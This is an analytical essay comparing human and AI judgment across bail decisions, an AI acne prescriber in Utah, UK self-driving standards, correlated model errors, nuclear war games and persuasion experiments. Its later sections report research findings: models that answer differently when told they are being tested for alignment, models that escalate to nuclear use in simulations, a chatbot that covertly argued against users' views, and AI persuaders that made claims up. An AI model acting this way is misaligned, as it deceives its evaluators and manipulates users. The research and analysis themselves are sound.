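Using data from New York City, Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that an algorithm could reduce crime by up to about a quarter without jailing more people, or reduce jailing by about 42% without more crime. These estimates assume that the algorithm could choose among all defendants, so the researchers had to infer how jailed defendants would have behaved from released defendants with similar records. They also trained an algorithm to predict the judges' decisions, and concluded that judges treat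 "noise" as useful information, which would explain why a simple prediction could outperform an experienced judge. But an algorithm that predicts one outcome better isn't necessarily better at the whole job, because a judge may care about more than that outcome, for example by treating a risk of violence as much worse than a missed court date.

A randomised experiment avoids some of these assumptions. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyses one in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge at a first hearing chooses between cash bail and a "signature bond", which requires no deposit. A scoring system called the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) uses a defendant's age and criminal history to predict whether they will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. A formula then turns the scores into a recommendation. The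 experiment randomised whether the judge saw this recommendation in each of 1,891 cases.

A judge can make two kinds of error here. A false negative is a signature bond for someone who then goes wrong, and a false positive is cash bail for someone who would have behaved well without it. Nobody can count the false positives directly. But random assignment means that, apart from chance, the same share $g$ of defendants would behave well in both groups. Each of them gets either a signature bond, which the researchers can count as a true negative, or cash bail, which is a false positive. The false positive share is therefore $FP = g - TN$, and the difference between the groups is

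$$FP_{\text{with}} - FP_{\text{without}} = TN_{\text{without}} - TN_{\text{with}}$$

The unknown $g$ cancels when we subtract one group's share of false positives from the other's. If 60% of all defendants in one group get a signature bond and behave well, and 62% do in the other, the second group's share of false positives is 2 percentage points lower, whatever the total share is in each group.

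The counts in the paper give the following percentages.

| | Judge alone | Judge with PSA | PSA alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 | 1,891 |
| Cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% | 35.9% |
| Disagreement with the PSA | 30.1% | 24.5% | – |

Judges agreed with the recommendation more often when they saw it, but seeing it made no statistically significant difference to their error rates, either overall or for male, female, white or non-white defendants. The researchers estimated that even showing the recommendation only in the cases where it seemed most useful would prevent about one error per hundred cases.

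No defendant had a decision from the PSA alone, so the third column needs a different method. In 20.7% of the cases that the judge decided alone, the PSA recommended cash bail but the judge gave a signature bond, and court records show how those people behaved. In 9.4% of cases, the judge required cash bail and the PSA did not recommend it. The outcomes for these people are unknown, but assuming the best and then the worst about them puts limits on how well the PSA could have done. Within those limits, the PSA alone would have imposed unnecessary cash bail significantly more often than the judge. Its overall error rate would also have been significantly higher when the outcome was violent crime. The two generally did not differ significantly in how often they wrongly let people go.

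The comparison also depends on how harmful each kind of error is. For violent crime, the judge did better than the PSA as long as a false negative was no more than about 2.9 times as harmful as a false positive. Many people would consider a missed violent crime far more harmful than that, and at those higher ratios the data don't show that either did better. For missed court dates, the judge did better only if a false positive was at least 1.63 times as harmful as a false negative. The PSA did not do better than the judge at any ratio tested, from 0.01 to 100.

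The same researchers gave Llama 3, an openly available language model, the facts that the PSA uses and asked it to choose. It was harsher than the judge and made more errors. This is weak evidence about AI systems in 2026, because Llama 3 is far less capable than current models and had only a dozen facts about each person.

The Wisconsin and New York studies addressed different questions, which helps explain why their results seem to contradict each other. Kleinberg and colleagues asked who should be in jail if the number of people in jail stays the same. Following the PSA would have meant cash bail for 36% of defendants, while the judge imposed it on 25%, and some of the PSA's extra false positives come from this harsher threshold rather than from ranking defendants badly. The threshold reflects local choices about how much risk to tolerate, so officials could change it without improving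 the predictions. Ben-Michael and colleagues also describe their results as an illustration based on interim data. In a wider review, Dyevre concludes that AI aids have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions, which suggests that an algorithm's accuracy alone is a poor guide to its effect in a courtroom.

### What 500 patients can establish

Utah regulators are reducing human review of an AI prescriber in stages. On October 5, 2026, Nolla Health began offering acne prescriptions through an app that scans the patient's face, asks for a medical history and chooses among eight creams and gels. According to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026), a physician checks every prescription for the first 100 patients before it is issued. The AI then prescribes on its own for another 400 patients, and a physician reviews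 those prescriptions weekly. After that, a physician checks at least 10% of prescriptions once a month.

Reaching the 100th patient isn't enough for the company to move on. According to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, physicians must have agreed with the AI at least 95% of the time, and the AI must have missed no "hard stops", which are rules that block or refer patients who are pregnant, under 18 or severely affected, among others. The office mentions "hundreds of cases" for this test, which is more than 100 patients would supply if each counted as one case.

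If none of the first 100 patients in such a record suffers a serious error, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 3% on the rate of serious errors, with 95% confidence. After 500 patients without a serious error, the limit is about 0.6%, and rarer problems would probably go unseen.

| True rate of serious errors | Chance of seeing at least one in 100 patients | Chance in 500 patients |
|---|---|---|
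| 1 in 100 | 63% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 39% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 5% |

A clean record like this may be good enough for acne creams. Nolla's chief executive told the Los Angeles Times that the likeliest side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. The same record would be very weak support for an AI system that set insulin doses, where an error in one patient out of 200 could be a disaster.

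The 95% agreement test is also less demanding with 100 cases than it looks. A system whose true agreement rate is 93% would still have about a 29% chance of passing, compared with only about 5% if the test used 500 cases. NDTV Profit's *AI Is Now Writing Prescriptions For Acne In This US State* reports a rate of just over 96% from Nolla's internal tests. A system with a true rate of 96% would have about a 21% chance of failing the 100-case test.

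The hard stops are more difficult to evaluate, because the evidence depends on how many patients should have triggered one. If only 5 of the first 100 should have, and the AI caught all 5, it could still be missing up to 45% of such patients. Nolla's medical adviser told KSL that the company had tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand (*Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*). Such tests can include as many difficult patients as the company likes, so they could supply much of the evidence that the live pilot can't. They are less useful for showing whether real patients answer the questions truthfully or take usable photographs.

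An AI can agree with doctors and still be wrong, and a 95% agreement rate is hard to interpret without knowing how often doctors agree with one another. An AI that agrees with each of two dermatologists 95% of the time is doing very well if they choose the same treatment in 90% of cases, but badly if they do so in 99%. Utah could measure this with little extra work, because the state initially requires two independent physicians to review every prescription. The physicians would have to choose a treatment before seeing the AI's choice, because doctors asked only to approve a reasonable prescription will often do so even if they would have written a different one.

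Reviewing prescriptions in advance also creates a selective labels problem. When a physician stops a prescription, nobody finds out whether it would have hurt the patient. Reviewing prescriptions afterwards gives better evidence about harm because patients have already used the treatment, but it exposes those patients to any errors. The state limits this exposure by requiring companies to report a severe adverse event within 24 hours and return to full human review.

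Pooling cases can also hide a problem within one group. In an earlier Utah pilot, the company Doctronic could reduce physician review of its AI-generated refills after 250 prescriptions in total. The state now requires 250 within each group of medications. If the original 250 had been spread evenly over ten groups without an error, that record would have ruled out error rates above about 1.2% overall, but only those above about 11% in any one group.

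Even a perfect trial of this kind wouldn't show whom the AI replaces. HealthDay puts a typical dermatologist's visit at $150 to $300, while the app costs about $5 a month plus the price of any medicine. Some of Nolla's patients would otherwise have seen a dermatologist, and others would have bought something at a pharmacy or done nothing. The pilot has no comparison group of similar patients without the app, so it can't measure what either kind of patient gains or loses by using it.

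### Is matching people enough?

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a human baseline in law. It requires the government to publish safety principles aimed at making self-driving vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, and making roads safer than they would be without these vehicles. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation that opened in June, proposes a standard of safety equivalent to that of careful and competent drivers. In October, the trade association techUK reported in *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government* that the department would analyse the responses next, and that Parliament must approve the final text before it takes effect.

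A careful and competent driver crashes less often than the average one. Suppose that drunk, distracted or reckless people drive 5% of the miles and have 40% of the crashes. Everyone else then has 60% of the crashes over 95% of the miles, so their crash rate is about 63% of the average (0.60/0.95). A driverless car with a crash rate 30% below average would be safer than the average driver but more dangerous than the careful one. Waymo's reported injury-crash rate, 82% below its benchmark, would be far lower than either driver's, so the choice between comparing with the average driver and the careful one matters most for systems that are only slightly safer than people.

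The government decided against a numerical target. Britain has no large driverless fleet yet, so driverless vehicles have covered too few miles there to give a statistically significant result, and crash rates become available only after a regulator has had to decide. Crash data are also unreliable in some places. The draft therefore lists ten principles that examiners can test through a vehicle's behaviour, such as anticipating hazards, obeying traffic laws and adapting to the weather. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering something similar for automated lane-keeping, where the system would have to drive as well as a person must to train as a driving examiner.

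Testing behaviour solves a problem, but it relies on the department's assumption that vehicles that behave like careful drivers will have similar accident rates. A driving test works for people partly because we can expect someone who passes to have many abilities the examiner never checks, such as recognising a child in a Halloween costume. The same inference is less safe for software, so the yearly reports on the fleet's performance that the Act requires will be important for checking the department's assumption.

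Some evidence suggests that the public wants AI systems to be safer than people, though it is weaker than one might expect. When the Law Commissions, which advise on legal reform, held a consultation, every respondent agreed that self-driving vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed about how much safer. In a later consultation, 56% of respondents supported the standard of a careful and competent driver and 39% opposed it. Some wanted a higher standard, while others doubted that the vehicles could meet this one. People who answer consultations are not a random sample of the public. A DG Cities survey found that safety was not a priority for many respondents, but that making vehicles safer than careful and competent drivers could significantly increase support. The survey measured what would make people keener on the technology, not what they would refuse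 to accept. In six government workshops, participants were more willing to accept the standard once they understood that it was higher than that of an average driver.

"Careful and competent" is already the legal benchmark for human drivers, according to the Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles*, so in one sense the legal standard is the same for people and machines. In practice it is stricter for machines, because a self-driving vehicle must meet the benchmark before it may drive at all, while many people who fall short of it keep their licences.

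There are several reasons to go further. A computer doesn't get tired or drunk, so a standard based on human limits may be far below what it can achieve. A stricter standard also leaves room for error in the estimate, because if regulators approve every system that appears to match people, some of those systems will actually be worse. And a fall in total injuries can hide an increase among cyclists or pedestrians, who never chose to use the vehicle. The draft principles address this last concern by telling developers to avoid a disproportionate increase in risk to any group. *Stewarts Responds To Department For Transport*, by Clinch and Chamberlayne, gives their law firm's view that the wording should be stronger. The firm objects in particular that asking vehicles to "be considerate around" vulnerable road users sounds weaker than the careful and competent standard.

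The main argument against a stricter standard is that it would delay cars that are already safer than human drivers. Suppose human drivers cause 1,000 injuries a year on a set of journeys, a car available now would cause 800, and one available in two years would cause 500. Allowing the first car now and replacing it later would prevent 400 injuries over those two years. Waiting is better only if early approval slows improvement, or if accidents involving the first car turn the public against the second. The case for waiting is therefore weak when a system has been shown to be safer than the people it replaces, but much stronger when the evidence covers only a few hundred patients or a few million miles. Industry respondents gave the department two other arguments against a stricter standard. They said that nobody has defined a measurable standard above "careful and competent", and that Britain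 would depart from emerging international rules by adopting one.

Dr. John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association, told the Los Angeles Times that AI tools which practise medicine on their own must be held to very high standards, "just as humans are", and he doubted that they could meet them. Part of the standard for humans is that doctors can be sued or lose their licence. Utah keeps this accountability by putting a licensed physician's name on every prescription. The company must also insure itself or buy malpractice cover, and it can't broadly disclaim liability for medical harm. But once physicians check only a tenth of the prescriptions, most will carry the name of a physician who has never looked at them. Having a name on the prescription gives an injured patient someone to sue but does little to prevent the injury.

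Britain instead moves responsibility away from the person in the car. Mondaq's *Robotaxis, ADAS And The Regulatory Framework For Self-driving Vehicles In Great Britain* notes that the Act gives drivers some immunity and creates new regulated bodies, and the draft principles make the body behind each authorised vehicle responsible for keeping it up to standard. Mondaq's *Consultation On The Wider Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that insurers will need the vehicle's data to establish whether a person or the software was driving when a crash happened, and that claims may involve manufacturers, software developers and fleet operators.

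Accountability problems are a better argument for clear liability rules than for a stricter limit on accident rates. Halving the number of crashes doesn't help someone who was hurt and can't find out who is responsible. A company that has to pay for every injury its system causes also has a reason to keep improving the system after it meets the legal standard, whichever group of people that standard is based on.

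## Does it matter if people and AI systems make different kinds of mistakes?

People can guard against mistakes they expect. Hospital staff mark the limb a surgeon should operate on and count the instruments afterwards because they know how surgeons go wrong. The security specialist Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders give both examples in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* (Schneier on Security, January 2025). They argue that AI errors stand out more for their strangeness than for their number or severity, so checks designed around human weaknesses may miss them.

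On their account, human mistakes cluster at the edges of what a person knows. Someone who gets one calculus problem wrong will probably get others wrong too, and will often admit to not knowing calculus. People also make more mistakes when they are tired, which is why casinos rotate their dealers. A language model's mistakes are spread more evenly across subjects, and it sounds equally confident whether it is right or wrong. It might be as likely to fail at calculus as to suggest that cabbages eat goats. A supervisor who checks only the hard cases would miss many of the model's errors.

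The essay gives examples of this pattern but no measurements, and it allows for exceptions. Rewording a question can change a model's answer, but pollsters find that it can change people's answers too. Some tricks for getting a model to break its rules, such as pretending to be someone else, would also work on a receptionist. Others, such as spelling out a dangerous request in pictures made of typed characters, would not fool any human.

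### Do models make the same mistakes as each other?

If AI errors were scattered at random, different models would seldom fail on the same questions. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) tested 37 models on more than 12,000 exam questions, and all 37 got the same 160 wrong. If each model had independently missed half of the questions, the expected number missed by all 37 would be less than one ten-millionth. Some questions are harder than others, which could explain many of the shared failures, so the models' choice of wrong answer is more revealing. Each question had nine wrong options. If the models had picked among them at random, the most popular one would have drawn about 23% of the models, but its actual share ranged from about 23% to 100%.

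Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On a leaderboard with 71 models, the average was 60%, compared with 33% for random choices among three wrong options. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and usually more options per question, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices. Models from the same company agreed more often than others. So did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them on different architectures. Adding a second model from another supplier therefore protects less against errors than it seems to, and this protection may weaken as models improve.

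Newer results support the same conclusion. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, a benchmark from October 2026, models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. If the 15 models' errors were independent, their majority would be right about 98% of the time even if each model were right only 75% of the time.

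Random guessing is too low a baseline for these comparisons because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Suppose that 70% of the models that miss a question choose one wrong answer, and the rest split evenly between two others. Two unrelated models that both miss the question will agree with probability 0.70² + 0.15² + 0.15², or about 54%, rather than the 33% expected if they chose among the three wrong answers at random. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) corrects for this by comparing each pair's agreement with how often other models agree when they miss the same question. The correction helps identify models that are unusually alike, but it doesn't protect someone who relies on several models, because a tempting wrong answer can mislead that person whether or not the models are related.

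These studies show that models' errors are far from random, but they do not quite refute Schneier and Sanders. Most of the evidence comes from multiple-choice questions. Kim and colleagues also found correlated errors when 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, but neither format gives models much opportunity to fail in the bizarre ways the essay describes. Two models can also fail on the same questions even if users cannot predict which ones.

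### A thousand reviewers and a thousand copies

Errors are correlated when several decision-makers tend to make them on the same cases. The correlation is strongest when the decision-makers are copies of one model.

Suppose a health service has 1,000 prescriptions to review each day. It could give one to each of 1,000 people, who err independently 1% of the time. They would average 10 errors a day and nearly always make between 3 and 20. It could instead use 1,000 copies of an AI system that also has a 1% error rate. In the extreme case, the day's prescriptions all share some feature that the model either handles correctly or doesn't, so the copies make no errors on 99% of days and 1,000 errors on the other 1%.

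| | Independent people | Copies that fail together |
|---|---|---|
| Average errors a day | 10 | 10 |
| Chance of at least one error | 99.996% | 1% |
| Chance of more than 30 errors | less than one in a million | 1% |
| Average of the squared number of errors | 110 | 10,000 |

If every error does the same harm, the two arrangements carry the same risk. But harm often grows faster than the number of errors. A hospital can treat ten patients who took the wrong drug, but a thousand on the same day would overwhelm it, and some would die who could otherwise have been saved. If harm grows with the square of the number of errors $X$, expected harm is proportional to

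$$E[X^2] = \mathrm{Var}(X) + (E[X])^2$$

For the independent people, this is 9.9 + 100, or about 110. For the copies, it is 0.01 × 1,000², or 10,000, so the copies are about 91 times as risky even though the error rate is the same.

The copies are safer when a single error can do all the damage. If the reviewers were guarding a secret that any one of them could give away, one of the independent people would almost certainly reveal it on the first day, while the chance that the copies would reveal it that day is only 1%. A thousand simultaneous errors are also easier to notice than ten, so the hospital may find the cause sooner.

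Real copies fall between these extremes. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured how strongly errors correlate between copies of the same model that answer the same forecasting questions. The average correlation was 0.68, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that the copies always fail together. When $N$ forecasters have an average error correlation of $\rho$, pooling their answers is about as useful as pooling those of

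$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho}$$

independent forecasters. Ten copies with a correlation of 0.68 are worth about 1.4 independent forecasters, and a thousand are worth only about 1.5. In the experiment, a market of ten copies was right 67.6% of the time, no better than one copy working alone, which was right 70.2% of the time.

The copies in that study all faced the same questions. Copies that review different patients' prescriptions should have less correlated errors, unless something such as a new drug name causes errors in every case. Even copies that face the same question don't always agree. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models each question five times, shuffling the answer options each time. On questions about whether to escalate a conflict, a model gave the same answer all five times in only 43% of cases.

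### People also make mistakes together

Human reviewers' mistakes aren't independent either. Doctors learn from the same textbooks and follow the same guidelines, professions go through fashions, and junior staff defer to senior ones. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) cites research showing that when people see one another's forecasts, the forecasts become less diverse and can become less accurate on average. It also mentions banks that used the same risk models and appeared diversified until they failed together.

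The available figures suggest that people's errors are less correlated than those of models, but still correlated enough to matter. Spiro gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. By the formula above, a thousand people with correlations in that range are worth between about 3 and 10 independent forecasters. That is better than 1.5, but so far below a thousand that human levels of correlation already remove most of the safety people expect from large numbers.

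Spiro compared this range with three older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, whose errors on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77. Spiro's method probably exaggerates the contrast. It defines an error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Two forecasters who answered "50%" to every question would therefore have perfectly correlated errors, because the outcomes are the same for both, even though neither held any particular misconception. The human range is comparable only if the errors behind it were calculated in the same way.

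The same study suggests that some of the models' errors came from people. Before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, human forecasters' biases varied by topic in much the same way as the models' biases do, with a correlation of 0.87. This is weak evidence because it covers only five topics, but the similarity makes sense for systems that learned from human writing.

If people defer to AI, their errors could become more alike. When a thousand doctors consult the same chatbot, their judgments are no longer independent. Spiro looked for such an effect in 179 forecasts that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release and found no significant influence from the models. But the study had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, and its participants were skilled forecasters, who may be among the people least likely to copy a chatbot.

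### Experts and models in the same crisis

Experts disagree about the right decision in a military crisis, so nobody can count errors. Researchers can still give people and models the same imaginary crisis and compare their choices.

For *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) recruited 214 national security specialists and divided them into 48 teams. Each team advised the US president during a confrontation between an American carrier group and Chinese militia boats near Taiwan. In the second round, the teams learned that a new AI-enabled weapon had misfired and caused Chinese casualties. The researchers gave the same briefing to three OpenAI models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o) and told them to simulate whole teams of human players.

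Of the 21 possible actions, GPT-3.5 chose 16 about as often as the experts did. The figure was 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. The results are mixed, although commentators often cite the study as evidence that models are more aggressive than people. In the first round, the models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired on. When the models simulated a discussion before deciding, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were about as aggressive as the experts, while GPT-4o tended to be more aggressive.

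The discussions differed more clearly. The simulated advisers rarely disagreed, which Lamparth and colleagues call "farcical harmony". Describing every adviser as a strict pacifist or as an aggressive sociopath did not significantly change the decisions. A president consults several people partly so that one of them will object to a bad plan, and these simulated teams would have provided little of that protection. However, the models are now several generations old, and imitating a team is a different task from giving advice.

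The most widely reported successor, *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), had no human players. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could be different. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) reports that battlefield nuclear weapons were used in 95% of the games. All-out nuclear war occurred only three times, twice because a rule randomly turned a chosen action into a more extreme one. No model chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering. According to Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), a side whose opponent used nuclear weapons de-escalated only 25% of the time.

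*Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure*, King's College London's summary of Payne's study, contrasts this behaviour with the taboo against nuclear weapons that human leaders have observed since 1945. This compares models in a game with people in real crises. Human players may also behave more aggressively in games than real leaders do. League and Dawson (2026) note in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* that war games strongly bias their players towards action.

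Jensen and colleagues obtained a very different figure. They asked eight models to choose one of several responses to 76 nuclear crises, and every model chose nuclear use less than 2% of the time. Nuclear threats were much more common, at between 8% and 22% depending on the model. Part of the gap between 2% and 95% comes from the unit, since Jensen and colleagues counted single decisions and Payne counted whole games. Payne's games had about 31 decisions each, including both sides. If every decision carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, the share of games with at least one such decision would be

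$$1 - 0.98^{31} \approx 47\%$$

The rest of the gap must come from something else, such as the models, the scenarios or the effect of facing an opponent over many turns.

Small changes to a game can greatly change how AI players behave. In Payne's games, GPT-5.2 used battlefield nuclear weapons 17% of the time when there was no deadline and every time when there was one, although the games with deadlines also had different stories. League and Dawson simulated a border crisis between two nuclear powers and found that AI players avoided war, even after one side received extra nuclear weapons. Nuclear strikes began when that side was explicitly told to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson suspect that the objective matters more than the model, while Panda and Reddie blame training texts that discuss threats and resolve far more than compromise. Both explanations could be right,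 and League and Dawson acknowledge that a few runs of each version cannot distinguish between them.

In one exercise, experts thought the AI player was too restrained. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes a game in which 15 NATO defence attachés and senior officers faced ChatGPT 4.0, which played Russia, in a scenario where a Russian drilling platform had appeared in Norwegian waters. The AI applied steady pressure through armed coast guard ships, export bans and staged news footage, but never made a nuclear threat. Specialists on Russia said the country's actual leaders are more volatile. The AI's instructions included a penalty for escalation, which probably explains much of its caution.

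These results do not establish whether models are more or less warlike than people. That would require comparable human players with the same information and options. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) comes closer to this design by giving six recent models the reading materials and action menus from four crisis exercises that US university students had played, but students are a questionable baseline for how a cabinet would decide. Jensen and colleagues have no human answers, because experts disagree so much that a useful baseline would need a wide range of them.

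Games also have no real consequences, and models can react to signs that they are being tested. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. Their average rating was 20.7, but it fell to 7.3 when the prompt began with a statement that they were being tested for alignment with human values. All 20 models became less willing. The most common main influence on their ratings also changed, from the chance of success (17 models) to civilian casualties (12 models). People behave differently under observation too, but a model's answer to a safety test may be an especially poor guide to the advice it gives when the prompt doesn't mention a test.

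The language of a question can change an AI model's answer. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) gives a model nine fixed rounds of a dispute between two invented countries and asks for the final decision, changing only the language. Jensen and colleagues report that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. A government that tests an AI adviser in one language may therefore learn little about its advice in another.

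Models in the games sometimes expressed doubt, which also complicates the claim that they make mistakes without any sign of it. In one of Payne's games, Claude noted that it might be underestimating the risks of escalation, then threatened a strategic nuclear strike on the same turn. GPT-5.2 also described its own weaknesses accurately without correcting them. An adviser's doubts are useful only if they affect the advice or prompt someone to check it, and the doubts in these games did neither.

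### When different mistakes are an advantage

A second reviewer is useful mainly for catching what the first one misses, so a less accurate reviewer can still be valuable if they make different mistakes. Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, makes this argument about laboratory safety, in reply to researchers who considered models unsafe for laboratories because none spotted more than 70% of hazards. Suppose a scientist spots 80% of hazards and an AI system spots 70%. If their misses are independent, the chance that both miss a hazard is 0.20 × 0.30, or 6%, so together they catch 94%.

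That result depends on independence. If the correlation between their misses is $\rho$, the probability that both miss a hazard is

$$0.06 + \rho\sqrt{0.2 \times 0.8 \times 0.3 \times 0.7} \approx 0.06 + 0.18\rho$$

| Who checks | Hazards missed |
|---|---|
| Scientist alone | 20% |
| AI system alone | 30% |
| Both, with independent misses | 6% |
| Both, with a correlation of 0.3 | about 11.5% |
| Scientist who simply accepts the AI's verdict | 30% |

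A correlation of 0.3 removes about 40% of the benefit, but the pair still does much better than the scientist alone. The case in the last row is more dangerous, because a scientist who stops looking when the AI finds nothing will miss more hazards than one without an AI system. Radpour also calls uncritical deference the most dangerous situation.

Radpour expects human and AI errors to be mostly independent because a model does not get tired, develop tunnel vision or grow used to cutting corners. The argument is convincing for lapses of attention. A scientist on a night shift who spots only half of the hazards would catch 85% with the same AI system's help if the two missed hazards independently. The argument is less convincing for mistakes of knowledge, because a model that learned from textbooks may share their errors and so be less able to correct a false belief held across the profession.

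False alarms also limit the benefit. Radpour treats them as a nuisance compared with a missed hazard, which is reasonable when they are rare. But suppose 10 of 1,000 laboratory steps are hazardous, and the AI flags 70% of those and 5% of the safe ones. It will raise about 7 correct alarms and 50 false ones. A scientist who gets about seven false alarms for every real one may soon ignore them all, including the correct ones, and the AI will then be no help.

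Someone must also be able to tell which of two conflicting answers is right. A scientist can often check whether a flagged hazard is real by looking at the equipment, but legal questions are harder to settle this way. In the Colombian benchmark, at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but the majority vote was right on only 84.3%, because no simple rule could identify which model had the correct answer.

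Schneier and Sanders suggest asking a model the same question several times in slightly different ways and combining the answers, since a machine won't lose patience. This can catch occasional mistakes, and disagreement between the answers is a sign that a person should check the case. But it doesn't help with a mistake the model makes every time. In the nuclear benchmark, Gemini gave the most consistent answers about escalation of any model and also chose to use nuclear weapons most often.

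## How does a person's influence over others differ from an AI system's?

Bad advice about a war does harm only if somebody acts on it, so the danger that a person or an AI system poses depends partly on their influence over others. AI systems can now beat skilled people at argument, at least in writing, but they mostly lack the other ways a powerful person can influence people.

### The channels of influence

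Argument gives people reasons. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) distinguishes this kind of persuasion, whose reasons people can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which relies on deception. Status makes people listen to someone because of who they are. Money pays for advertising and staff, and office lets its holder give orders that others have to follow. Loyalty can lead people to take personal risks for someone, as when most of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave after its board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023. Whoever controls a platform, such as a social network, decides what its users are likely to see.

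| Channel | A powerful person | An AI system in its own right | What it can borrow from its owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argument | A few conversations at a time | Very many conversations at once | Instructions on what to argue for |
| Status | Fame, expertise, reputation | Some, because many users trust its answers | A trusted brand |
| Money | Personal wealth | None | A budget or a payment account |
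| Office | The legal powers of a post | Practically none | Influence over an official who takes its advice |
| Loyalty | Staff, allies and supporters | Some users' attachment to it | Little, because supporters are loyal to the owner |
| Control of a platform | Yes, for an owner or manager | None | The feed, search engine or app in which it runs |

An AI system lacks money mainly because it can't own property. The AI-run companies that Arbel and colleagues propose would change that.

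Some evidence supports the entry for status. Qazinform's *AI warning labels do not work* describes an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read AI-written arguments about public policy. The researchers told some of them that an expert AI system had written the text, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing. Support for the policies rose by nearly 10 percentage points on average, with no meaningful difference between the labels. People apparently gave an unnamed machine about as much credit as an unnamed expert. The experiment did not test the kind of status that matters most in politics, which is that of a famous person whom readers already admire.

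### AI systems against skilled persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments comprising 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, each participant rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a persuader, and then rated it again. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. The persuader was a human or one of several AI models, assigned at random, and participants weren't told which. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The figures below are shifts in agreement relative to that group.

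| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The experts had good reason to try hard, since they competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters, four of whom were world champions, chose the issues and spent about eight paid hours researching them. Coaching then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. In a comparison within a single experiment, the AI led the coached debaters by 4.1 points. The same method gives a gap of 6.0 points before coaching, but the debaters' own improvement was too small to be statistically significant.

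The AI seems to have won by writing more. It averaged 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6). Factual claims per conversation also fell from about 37 to 12. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted the shift in opinion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants could barely tell when a persuader had made things up. The AI's advantage may therefore be smaller in speech, since people can't take in 300 words as quickly by listening as by reading, but nobody tested that.

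In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised £824,297 for the same charity between 2016 and 2023. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased donations by 6.6 pence per person and the AI by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. The ratio is imprecise, because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. Giving away part of an unexpected pound is also much easier than agreeing to a monthly donation.

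All of these persuaders were strangers to the people they talked to. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the AI's advantage may not extend to competitors whom the audience already knows and trusts, and that experienced politicians or salespeople might do better than debaters. The experiments therefore compare AI systems and people only on argument, and exclude nearly everything else that makes a person influential.

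### Reach, persistence and reply

Those participants had also agreed to listen. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested an AI that could argue only when the subject came up naturally. The study randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups. One group used a chatbot for eight weeks that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy. Another used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. The eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question, while the single open conversation moved it by 21.

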